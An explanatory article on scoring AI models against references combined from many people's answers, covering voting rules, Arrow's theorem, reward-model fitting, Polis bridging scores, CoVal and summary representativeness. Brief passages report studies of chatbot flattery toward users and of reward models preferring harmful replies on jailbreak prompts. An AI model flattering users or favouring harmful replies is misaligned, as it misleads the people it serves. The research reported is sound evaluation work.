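# Judging an AI model's alignment against a combined answer from many people

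## What is a consensus reference, and how is a model scored against one?

A consensus reference is a single label, ranking, score or text that an evaluator builds from many people's answers and uses as the target when scoring an AI model. These models are mostly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike an arithmetic test, a test of whether a chatbot gives acceptable advice about a family quarrel has no ready-made answers, so the evaluator asks people and combines their replies into an answer key. Researchers call a model "aligned" with people to the extent that its behaviour fits what those people want or value, and they often report closeness to a consensus reference as a measure of alignment.

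An evaluator can build a "consensus" reference even when people agree on little. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 people whether a parent should secretly read a 14-year-old's messages. Forty-five say never, 35 say only if there are signs of danger, and 20 say yes. "Never" is the plurality answer, meaning that more people gave it than any other, but it is not the majority answer, because 55 people said something else. If the evaluator uses "never" as the reference, a model that answers "only if there are signs of danger" gets no credit, even though 35 people gave the same answer.

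### From a population to a score

The evaluator begins by choosing the reference population, the people whose answers will define success. For the message question, these could be parents, teenagers, all adults in one country or the readers of a parenting forum, and there is no reason to expect the same shares from each. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, stresses that a national average and an age group's average are different targets even when both come from the same questionnaire. Dividing a sample into groups can also leave very few people in each. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) compared models with residents of seven countries in four settings, such as healthcare and education. It had 112 human participants, an average of four for each of the 28 combinations of country and setting.

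The wording of the question can also affect the score. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a test of this with moral judgments. People and models gave nearly identical ratings to the original scenarios. On reworded versions, people changed their ratings a good deal (the correlation between their old and new ratings was only 0.54), while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely kept theirs. A model can therefore match a reference under one wording and miss it under another without changing its answers. The wording includes the list of permitted answers. If the message question offers only "yes" and "no", the 35 people with a conditional view have to pick a side, and the evaluator never learns their actual opinion.

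The evaluator then decides how many people will answer each question. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describe the conventional practice as collecting three to five labels per item and reducing them to one by plurality vote. That is very few for a divided question. If panels of five are drawn at random from a large population with the same 45/35/20 split, "never" wins outright in about 41% of them, another answer wins outright in about 29%, and the remaining 30% have a tie for first place. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from simulations on real rating data that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item, and that the best number depends on the metric.

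The next step is to remove unreliable responses. Shen and colleagues included two attention checks in their questionnaire, which told participants which option to pick, and discarded responses that failed. Few people would object to that. Answers that look odd but may be sincere are harder to judge. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish noise, which comes from inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which comes from people's differing beliefs and experiences. A filter that removes anyone who disagrees with most of the panel can remove both. In the message question, it could remove the 20 people who said yes.

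The remaining answers go through an aggregation rule, which turns them into one. Kraus and Kroll describe a "majority wins" rule, which keeps the most common label and discards the rest, and harmonisation, in which annotators talk through their disagreements or an extra annotator breaks the tie. Different rules can produce different results from the same answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation as a social-science measurement problem, therefore counts aggregation functions as part of the measuring instrument, alongside annotation guidelines and scoring rules.

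Last, the evaluator needs an answer from the model and can get it in several ways. Shen and colleagues asked each model every question in eight versions and averaged the ratings. Others sample many replies to one prompt, read the probability the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to estimate the percentages itself. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. The evaluator then compares the model's answer with the reference, using a scoring rule that suits its form.

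### Forms of reference and the scores that go with them

With a majority label, the usual score is exact match, which checks whether the model gives the same label. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and takes the verdict in each post's top comment as a "normative ground truth of human consensus". This is only loosely a majority label, since the top comment is one person's verdict that other readers voted up. Exact match is also by far the most common metric in LLM benchmarks (standard test sets) generally. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks on all subjects and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring.

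A mean rating allows partial credit, because the evaluator can measure how far the model's rating is from the mean. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes models' ratings of short moral scenarios, subtracts the average human rating from a 2015 study, and averages the differences for each type of moral concern. The models ranked the types of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did but rated disloyalty less severely, so they would score better on order alone than on distance. Because these differences are signed, they can cancel out across scenarios. Using absolute differences, as Shen and colleagues did, prevents this.

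The natural score for a combined ranking is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *DSArena* (2026), which compares models as data scientists, fitted a ranking to 2,038 human votes between pairs of reports. It used the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each competitor a strength such that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. It also had three LLMs vote on a sample of 500 comparisons, fitted a ranking to each LLM's votes, and correlated each of these rankings with the human ranking from the same comparisons. Here the human ranking is the reference against which the three voting LLMs are scored.

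A reference can also be a written summary. The nearest current case is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), in which people and LLMs judged how well summaries of many opinions represented an individual one. That study tested the summaries themselves, but an evaluator can use such a summary as an answer key. One simple way to score a reply against it is by word overlap. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes an earlier rule for factual questions that counted a reply as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer exceeded 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how many words appear in both texts in the same order, so it can miss a paraphrase. For example, it would miss the similarity between "Never read them in secret" and "a teenager's privacy always comes first", which have no words in common.

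Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, for the comparison. In the method that *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes, the judge receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact one. The judge scores the reply twice, with the texts in different orders. The evaluator divides each score by four and averages the results, so a 4 and a 2 come to 0.75.

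The judge then needs checking too. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, correlations between LLM and human judgments never exceeded 0.4. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of flattery in chatbots, had more success with narrower yes-or-no labels, where its judge matched the majority vote of three annotators more than 83% of the time. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing a judge with an averaged human score makes the judge look closer to people than it is, unless a human rater who did not contribute to the average is compared with that average too. With that correction, the paper's 42 judges reached only 58–66% of the human level of agreement on subjective criteria.

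Finally, the reference can be a short list of agreed criteria, and the score is the share of those criteria that a reply meets. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset, a crowd wrote and rated criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) cut them to at most four per prompt.

### Keeping the shares

Most of these references leave out how many people held each view. Korn and Welty describe two comments that share the plurality label "toxic", although raters lean towards it much more clearly for one than for the other. The alternative is to keep the response distribution, the share of respondents who give each possible answer. For the message question, it is 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps all the individual verdicts on 22,451 posts from the same Reddit forum, whereas earlier work kept only one per post.

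To compare a model with a distribution, the evaluator needs shares from the model as well, for instance by asking it the same question one hundred times. Total variation distance then measures the gap. For human shares P and model shares Q,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. It is also the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the shares to match. Two invented models show how it behaves:

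| | Never | Only if danger | Yes | Distance from the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | – |
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The total variation distance is (0.55 + 0.35 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.55 for Model A and (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10 for Model B. Under exact match with the plurality answer, Model A is right every time and Model B only 40% of the time. Pandita and Homan include both kinds of metric in their experiments. Matching the shares is one of several targets that researchers have proposed for models facing human disagreement.

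### What a high score can support

Whether Model A's perfect match is a good result depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude from it. Psychologists treat this as a question of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a still-influential 1995 article, Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret a test score and act on it, not of the test itself. A score that is valid evidence for a modest claim can be poor evidence for an ambitious one.

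Messick named two threats to a test's validity. The test may leave out important parts of what it should measure, or it may pick up something irrelevant, as word-overlap scores do when they depend on a model's phrasing. Agreement among raters doesn't protect against either. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of UCLA researchers who worked hard to make raters agree on how violent television programmes were. The raters did agree, but under a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Only 53.4% of the AI benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

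Evaluators who use a consensus reference may have any of three claims in mind. The most modest is that the model gives the most common answer. Model A's score supports this directly if the sample was large enough and came from the right population, though a different answer might have been the most common under another wording.

A stronger claim is that the model represents the people asked. Model A's score is poor evidence for that, since the model never gives the answers that 55 of the 100 people chose. Model B matches the shares much better, but even close agreement on answers may not be enough if representing people includes their reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five LLMs and two groups of people (125 and 742) about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported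 it. The models ranked the physician's moral character as people did, but they portrayed the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. A score based only on the character ratings would not have shown this difference.

The third claim is that the model gives the right answer. This depends on the further assumption that the most common answer is right, or at least likely to be, which the survey cannot establish. If secret reading is justified when a child is in danger, Model A and the 45 people it matches are wrong, but its score stays the same. Evaluators sometimes treat human answers differently even within one study. *ELEPHANT* uses crowd verdicts on Reddit posts as ground truth when testing whether a model wrongly takes the user's side. For its open-ended advice questions, it uses human replies only as a baseline and states that they are not the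 ground truth.

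## Which answer does each aggregation rule pick?

In the message question, 45 of the 100 people answered "never", 35 answered "only if there are signs of danger", and 20 answered "yes". Plurality picks "never", but several other rules pick "only if there are signs of danger" from the same answers. A model that gives this second answer would therefore fail under plurality and pass under those other rules.

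### Mode, median and mean

The mode (the plurality answer), the median and the mean are each the best single answer under a different definition of error. To compare them, we can number the answers 0 for "never", 1 for "only if there are signs of danger" and 2 for "yes".

| Reference | People who gave another answer | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (0) | **55** | 75 | 115 |
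| Mean (0.75) | 100 | 67.5 | **58.75** |
| Only if danger (1) | 65 | **65** | 65 |
| Yes (2) | 80 | 125 | 215 |

The mode, "never", differs from the fewest people's answers. The median is the middle answer when all 100 are ordered from 0 to 2. Here it is "only if danger", which has the smallest total distance from the answers. The mean has the smallest total squared distance, so a few distant answers shift it more than they shift the median.

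If every mismatch is equally bad, the evaluator should count mismatches and use the mode. But someone who thinks "never" would probably mind "yes" more than "only if there are signs of danger", which is a reason to measure how far apart the answers are. The mean depends on the number assigned to each answer. Here it is 0.75, which doesn't correspond to any answer, and it would have been 1.35 if the evaluator had numbered "yes" as 5. The median depends only on the order of the answers, and the mode can be found without ordering them.

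The mean also rewards exaggeration. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three raters who think a reply deserves 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. Their mean is 5. If the rater who thinks 3 reports 0 instead, the mean drops to 4, closer to that rater's real score of 3. The median is 6 in both cases.

### Second choices

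A single answer per person leaves out what people think of the alternatives. Suppose the evaluator asks for full rankings and gets these:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Never | Only if danger | Yes |
| 20 | Only if danger | Never | Yes |
| 15 | Only if danger | Yes | Never |
| 20 | Yes | Only if danger | Never |

The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, proposed comparing the options two at a time. An option that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner. Here the Condorcet winner is "only if danger", which beats "never" by 55 to 45 and "yes" by 80 to 20. It is also the median answer. No rival can beat the median here because the answers lie on a line and everyone ranks answers lower the further they are from their own in either direction.

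The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third. It picks "only if danger", which gets 135 points, while "never" gets 110 and "yes" gets 55. Plurality picks "never" because it counts only first places.

The plurality winner also depends on which options are listed. If the questionnaire had left out "yes", the 20 people who chose it would have chosen "only if danger", which would then have won by 55 to 45. Adding near-copies of an option, which social choice theorists call clones, can change the winner too. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly, 26% to each floor, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

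The Borda count has the opposite weakness, because clones can help an option. Suppose the message question also offers "a parent should never do this", and everyone ranks it directly below "never". With four options, first place is worth 3 points. "Never" now gets 210 points and "only if danger" gets 190, so adding a paraphrase has changed the winner. Head to head, "only if danger" still beats each version of "never" by 55 to 45.

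### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Head-to-head comparison has a problem of its own, which is that there may be no Condorcet winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Of 23 voters, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Three reasonable rules pick three different winners. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, the one for A over B, so B wins.

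Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options violates at least one of four conditions. The rule must turn any possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The collective order of A and B may depend only on how each person orders A and B, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, the rule must not be a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

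The Borda count fails the independence condition. In the 23-voter example, it ranks C above B, but if every voter moved A to last place without changing their order of B and C, B would lead C by 36 points to 33. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that any acceptable rule for combining rankings has to give up some independence. An evaluator's result can therefore depend on which other replies people rank.

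Arrow's theorem covers rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. On questions like the message question, where opinions fall along a single scale, pairwise majorities can't form a cycle, and choosing the median is safe. The theorem also leaves out how strongly people feel, because rankings don't contain that information.

### Answers with several parts

A written reference usually makes several connected claims, and majority voting can combine them into nonsense. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, start from a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Its three judges vote as follows:

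| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinion accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and it can arise even when the vote on the conclusion is unanimous. In their workplace example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three vote against buying it because each rejects a different premise.

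The same thing can happen when an evaluator builds a reference text claim by claim, keeping each claim that most respondents endorse. The text might say that parents may secretly read a child's messages if the child is in danger and there is no other way to help. It might also say that this child is in danger, that there is no other way to help, and that this parent must not read the messages. A model that reasons correctly from the first three claims will contradict the fourth. This can happen whether a person or a language model writes the text.

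List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any combination of consistent individual views and treat all people alike and all claims alike. When the claims include two independent ones and the claim that both are true, no such rule can guarantee a collective view that is complete and consistent and contains everything it implies.

The ways to avoid such contradictions all have drawbacks. A group can vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, but then the court would find the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. People must also agree on which claims are the premises. Alternatively, the group can endorse only claims with very large majorities. For *k* claims, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* rules out contradictions but leaves some claims undecided. With three claims, the court would need more than two-thirds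 of the judges, which means all three, so it would endorse nothing.

### The Borda count inside reward learning

Developers make the same choice of rule when they train chatbots, often without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that scores every reply. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. The reward model is itself a consensus reference, since it turns many people's judgments into one score per reply.

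The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry method, which DSArena used to rank data-science models. The method assumes that all the comparisons reflect one underlying set of scores, plus noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters have different preferences, the fitted scores rank the replies by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

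The reason is fairly simple. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, give a short proof. Write r(y) for the score of reply y. The method predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At the best fit,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = the average share of people who prefer y to z.

Each reply's predicted win rate against a random rival equals its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reply's score, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate or by Borda points. In the message example, "only if danger" wins an average of 67.5% of its comparisons with the other two answers, "never" wins 55% and "yes" wins 27.5%. These percentages are the Borda totals (135, 110 and 55) divided by 200.

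A chatbot trained on comparisons from these 100 people would therefore learn to favour "only if danger". If an evaluator then used the same people's plurality answer as the reference, the chatbot would fail. Some developers replace each pair's votes with the majority choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win.

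Borda is often a sensible compromise because it favours replies that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues also report the standard complaint that it can favour bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned with how strongly people feel. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each of 80 users and gives 50 points to each of the other 20, the average user gains 9.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out.

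Fitting a model to numerical ratings would recover the average benefit in this case, if people accurately reported how much each reply benefited them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank replies by average benefit using only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them. Comparisons do give the same ranking as average benefit under some conditions, for instance when individual tastes vary in the same way for every reply.

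The same paper tested the problem on real data in which raters had judged half the pairs of replies for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply to a safe one on 25.1% of "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on the harmlessness half did so on 3.7%, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. The paper's remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each reply. Choosing by the low end of that range reduced the preference for harmful replies from 25.1% to 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The disagreement in this data came from giving raters two different instructions, but the method can be used without knowing the source of a disagreement.

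### What recent work on alignment proves and proposes

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score each reply independently. Real reward models can't, because they have to generalise to replies that nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which score each reply by a weighted sum of its numerical features. They proved that the standard methods for training such models can violate unanimity, giving reply B a higher score than reply A even though everyone prefers A. Every standard voting rule satisfies unanimity in the ordinary voting setting.

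Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen, using an example with a single rater. With numbers filled in, three replies have these features:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (0, 0)
- C: (−0.01, 0.01)

The rater gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1, and so values A at 0.5, C at 0.005 and B at 0. If the size of the reward model's weights is limited, widening the gap between A and the other two improves the fit most, so nearly all the weight goes to the first feature. C's score becomes about −0.01, which puts it below B, although the only rater prefers C to B. When there are many raters, disagreement has a similar effect to the limit, because a wide gap between scores is penalized wherever people disagree.

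More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that polynomial reward models of any fixed degree and small neural networks can still violate unanimity. They also found that linear reward models satisfy unanimity in one setting, when the compared pairs differ equally in all directions and by equal amounts. Even then, the scores can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

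These are worst-case results, and large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that respects unanimity and pairwise majorities, provided that each person's ranking fits a linear model. The rule fills the collective ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the replies that a linear model can put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy drop the assumption about individual rankings in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026). They allow a separate correction to each reply's score and keep the corrections as small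 as possible. Corrections can't be computed for replies that don't exist yet, so they also train the linear part to make fewer violations without corrections. On a dataset of human preferences about deliberation, it made 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model, though most of the violations remained.

Another proposal replaces the single score with a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among the replies. A reply drawn from this lottery does at least as well, on average, as any rival reply or lottery in head-to-head votes. In the message example, the lottery always gives "only if danger", the Condorcet winner. For the cycle among the 23 voters, it gives B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C, the Borda winner, with 1/11. These probabilities differ from the shares of first choices, which are 9/23, 8/23 and 6/23. Nash learning from human feedback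 trains a chatbot towards this kind of lottery without first fitting a reward score.

Halpern and colleagues compare the two approaches by the average benefit people could lose in the worst case. As people's choices become more reliable, the worst-case loss from always giving the Borda winner becomes at least twice that from a maximal lottery. When each person supplies only one comparison, no other rule does substantially better than the lottery.

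With only one comparison per person, no aggregation rule can distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is evenly but strongly divided, since both produce a 50–50 split. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under fairly mild assumptions. For an evaluator, collecting a second comparison from each person could be an easier improvement than adopting a better voting rule.

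Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule openly. In one of their designs, a jury ranks the replies to each prompt, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before anyone trains a reward model. In another, a model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate a reply, and the developer combines predictions for a representative sample. The second design can cover far more people and prompts, but its result is only as good as the predictions. Arrow's theorem still applies to both designs, but outsiders can see which rule the developer used and argue for a different one.

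### Approval across groups

The rules so far treat respondents as one pool, so a large group can outvote a small one every time. Polis, an online platform for public consultation, uses a rule meant to prevent this. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Polis groups the participants into opinion clusters by their votes and multiplies a statement's approval rates across the clusters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the product as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority", since even a small group can keep the product low if its members are united in opposition.

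Take a cluster of 80 people and a cluster of 20:

| | Approval in the 80 | Approval in the 20 | Overall approval | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Statement 2 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Statement 1 is more popular overall, but Statement 2 has a much higher product of cluster approval rates. Polis also adds 1 to each cluster's approvals and 2 to its votes, so a cluster with no votes counts as 50% approval. If everyone votes, this changes the products to 0.12 for Statement 1 and 0.41 for Statement 2.

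Statement 2 is the better reference for testing whether a model can find positions acceptable to both sides, but it would be misleading as a report of what most people think. Using it also gives the 20 people a great deal of power over the other 80.

The result also depends heavily on how people are clustered. If the same 100 people fell into two clusters of 50, and each statement had the same level of support in both clusters, Statement 1 would score 0.55 and beat Statement 2. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the clustering method can change the scores considerably.

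*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) found that multiplying the clusters' approval rates favours equal numbers of supporters in each cluster rather than equal rates of support. Suppose 60 people approve of a statement, in a population with clusters of 70 and 30. If 60% of each cluster approves, the product is 0.36. If 30 people in each cluster approve, which is 43% of the larger one and all of the smaller one, the product rises to 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which would favour 60% approval in both clusters.

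Blair and colleagues mainly object that both platforms rely on a single division into groups, which may miss other important disagreements. They propose dividing the participants once for each statement, into those who approve of it and those who don't, then scoring the other statements on each division and averaging the results. One version gives a statement a higher score the more its supporters disagree with each other about the other statements. In tests on French election surveys and a Polis consultation about Seattle's minimum wage, their scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own.

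## Does a written summary represent the people it summarises?

Voting rules pick from a fixed list of answers, but a written reference can report several answers at once. For the message question, a summary could state how many of the 100 people gave each answer, and why. That would leave out very little, but a language model will leave out more when it has to fit hundreds of answers into a few paragraphs.

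Merging texts is fairly safe when the task has a right answer. In *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations*, Li (2024) had crowd workers and LLMs combine several people's answers to the same task, such as translating a sentence, and the combined answers were better than the originals. Translators who differ over a sentence have mostly chosen different words for the same meaning or made mistakes. But the 100 people hold different views, so a merged answer can misstate what some of them think.

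### How a model condenses many answers

Summarising the answers takes five steps, whether a developer runs them separately or in one prompt. The model extracts the points in each answer, merges points that mean the same thing, ranks the results, drops points that conflict with higher-ranked ones, and writes up what is left.

Each step can lose or change somebody's view. Suppose one parent writes, "I'd read them if she had talked about hurting herself, and I'd tell her afterwards." Extraction might keep the condition and lose the promise to tell her. Merging might group this parent with one who would read the messages after smelling cannabis, since both would act on signs of danger. But the first parent might think the second had no good reason to look. Ranking views by number of mentions favours common ones, and ranking them by strength of feeling favours those of emphatic people. When the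 model drops conflicts, it is likely to drop the answer of the 20 people who said yes, because they are the smallest group and their answer conflicts with both of the others.

The wording of a summary can distort the claims it keeps. "Some parents would make an exception" is true whether 5 people said so or 35. A summary that collects the most popular claims can also contradict itself, as the majority's views did in List and Pettit's court example.

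If the system also searches for the text it summarises, it can miss some views before the model reads anything. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search answers based on Reddit discussions, traces which communities the system retrieves, which posts and comments it selects, and how it rewrites them. Checking each stage can reveal where a view was lost, which is hard to tell from the final text alone.

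### CoVal's long and short lists

Readers can see some of these losses in OpenAI's CoVal, because Hitzig and colleagues published both the crowd's criteria and the shortened version. About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part. Each saw up to 20 invented prompts on value-laden topics. OpenAI had based the prompts on principles in its Model Spec, the guidelines for its models' behaviour. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt. They then rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. Language models filtered out unclear, irrelevant and self-contradictory criteria, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

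CoVal-full keeps all of these criteria, including those that conflict. For CoVal-core, OpenAI used language models and human reviewers to merge duplicates and choose up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In the full list, participants on average favoured presenting both sides, but they also favoured taking a clear, one-sided stance. The core list keeps only the criterion about presenting both sides. Another prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The core list leaves out both a request to avoid religious commentary and a request for Islamic context, which are in the full list. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

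Even four criteria can be hard to reconcile. One prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core list, a reply should keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, but it should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The chat version of GPT-5 got credit for both but lost half the marks because it neither encouraged the parent to express unconditional love nor provided a short script.

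The full version also combines people's ratings into a score for each reply. The score is the sum of the average ratings of the criteria the reply meets, each multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. Only the person who wrote in a criterion rated it, so a 10 from that person counts as much as an average of 5 from 16 people.

OpenAI then tested both versions on new replies to 140 of the prompts. Of the 982 participants, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new.

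| | CoVal-full | CoVal-core |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria per prompt | 15.4 on average | Up to 4 |
| Conflicting criteria | Kept | Removed |
| Match with the crowd's ranking, new replies | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Match with the crowd's ranking, original replies | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Match with one rater's choice, new replies | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |

The match with the crowd's ranking is the share of reply pairs that the score orders the same way as the crowd's averaged ranking, so guessing would get 0.5. This match can be much higher than the match with individuals. If, in every pair, 60% of people prefer reply A, a score that always favours A matches the crowd's ranking perfectly but gets 40% of individual choices wrong.

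The near-tie between 0.75 and 0.76 is only weak evidence that removing conflicts loses almost nothing, because the three replies to each prompt were closely related. One was the crowd's favourite from the original study, another was a rewrite of it that added up to three of the crowd's criteria, and the last was a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. If the favourite reply about basic income was a balanced overview, participants probably never saw a reply that took a side. The criteria that the core version drops can affect the result only if some replies meet them and others don't. With these replies, the two versions agreed on the order of about 90% of pairs.

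The crowd's ranking also averages out minority views, so a score can match it well without representing the people who hold them. The near-tie therefore shows that four criteria predict average preferences among variations on a popular reply about as well as fifteen do. It gives little evidence about whether those four represent the people who wanted something else.

The original replies were more varied because OpenAI had prompted a model to write from different points of view. On those replies, the full version did slightly better than the core version, at 0.61 against 0.58. We would expect this if the core version had lost something, but the gap is small and OpenAI gives no margin of error. The participants had also written their criteria after seeing these replies. A better test would use new replies that meet the dropped criteria and check which participants prefer them.

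### Do summaries cover minority opinions?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* asks people directly whether a summary represents them. For its dataset, DeliberationBank, 3,000 people in the United States each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions. Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinions and rated how well a summary represented them. The summaries didn't draw on these judges' opinions, so a low rating could mean that the summary had dropped the judge's view or that nobody in the sample had expressed it.

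The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, DeliberationJudge. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM. DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 LLMs, whose overall averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but did not improve further beyond that.

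To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries were less representative of the people who said yes than of everyone else, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

A second method used software to find unusual opinions, such as one that praised tariffs for restarting conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The two methods picked out largely different people. Many who thought they were in a minority had fairly ordinary opinions, and people with unusual opinions often didn't know it.

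The gaps are modest but consistent, and 0.08 is larger than the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores. The random split rules out group size as the explanation. The main doubt is that the judge model may give lower scores to vague or unusual opinions even when a summary covers them. Asking the people whose opinions were summarised would settle this.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reviews evidence that opinion summarisers can suppress minority views even when their summaries are close in meaning to one another. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examines whose voices are left out of summaries of parliamentary debates and warns that standard quality metrics don't adequately measure this kind of fairness.

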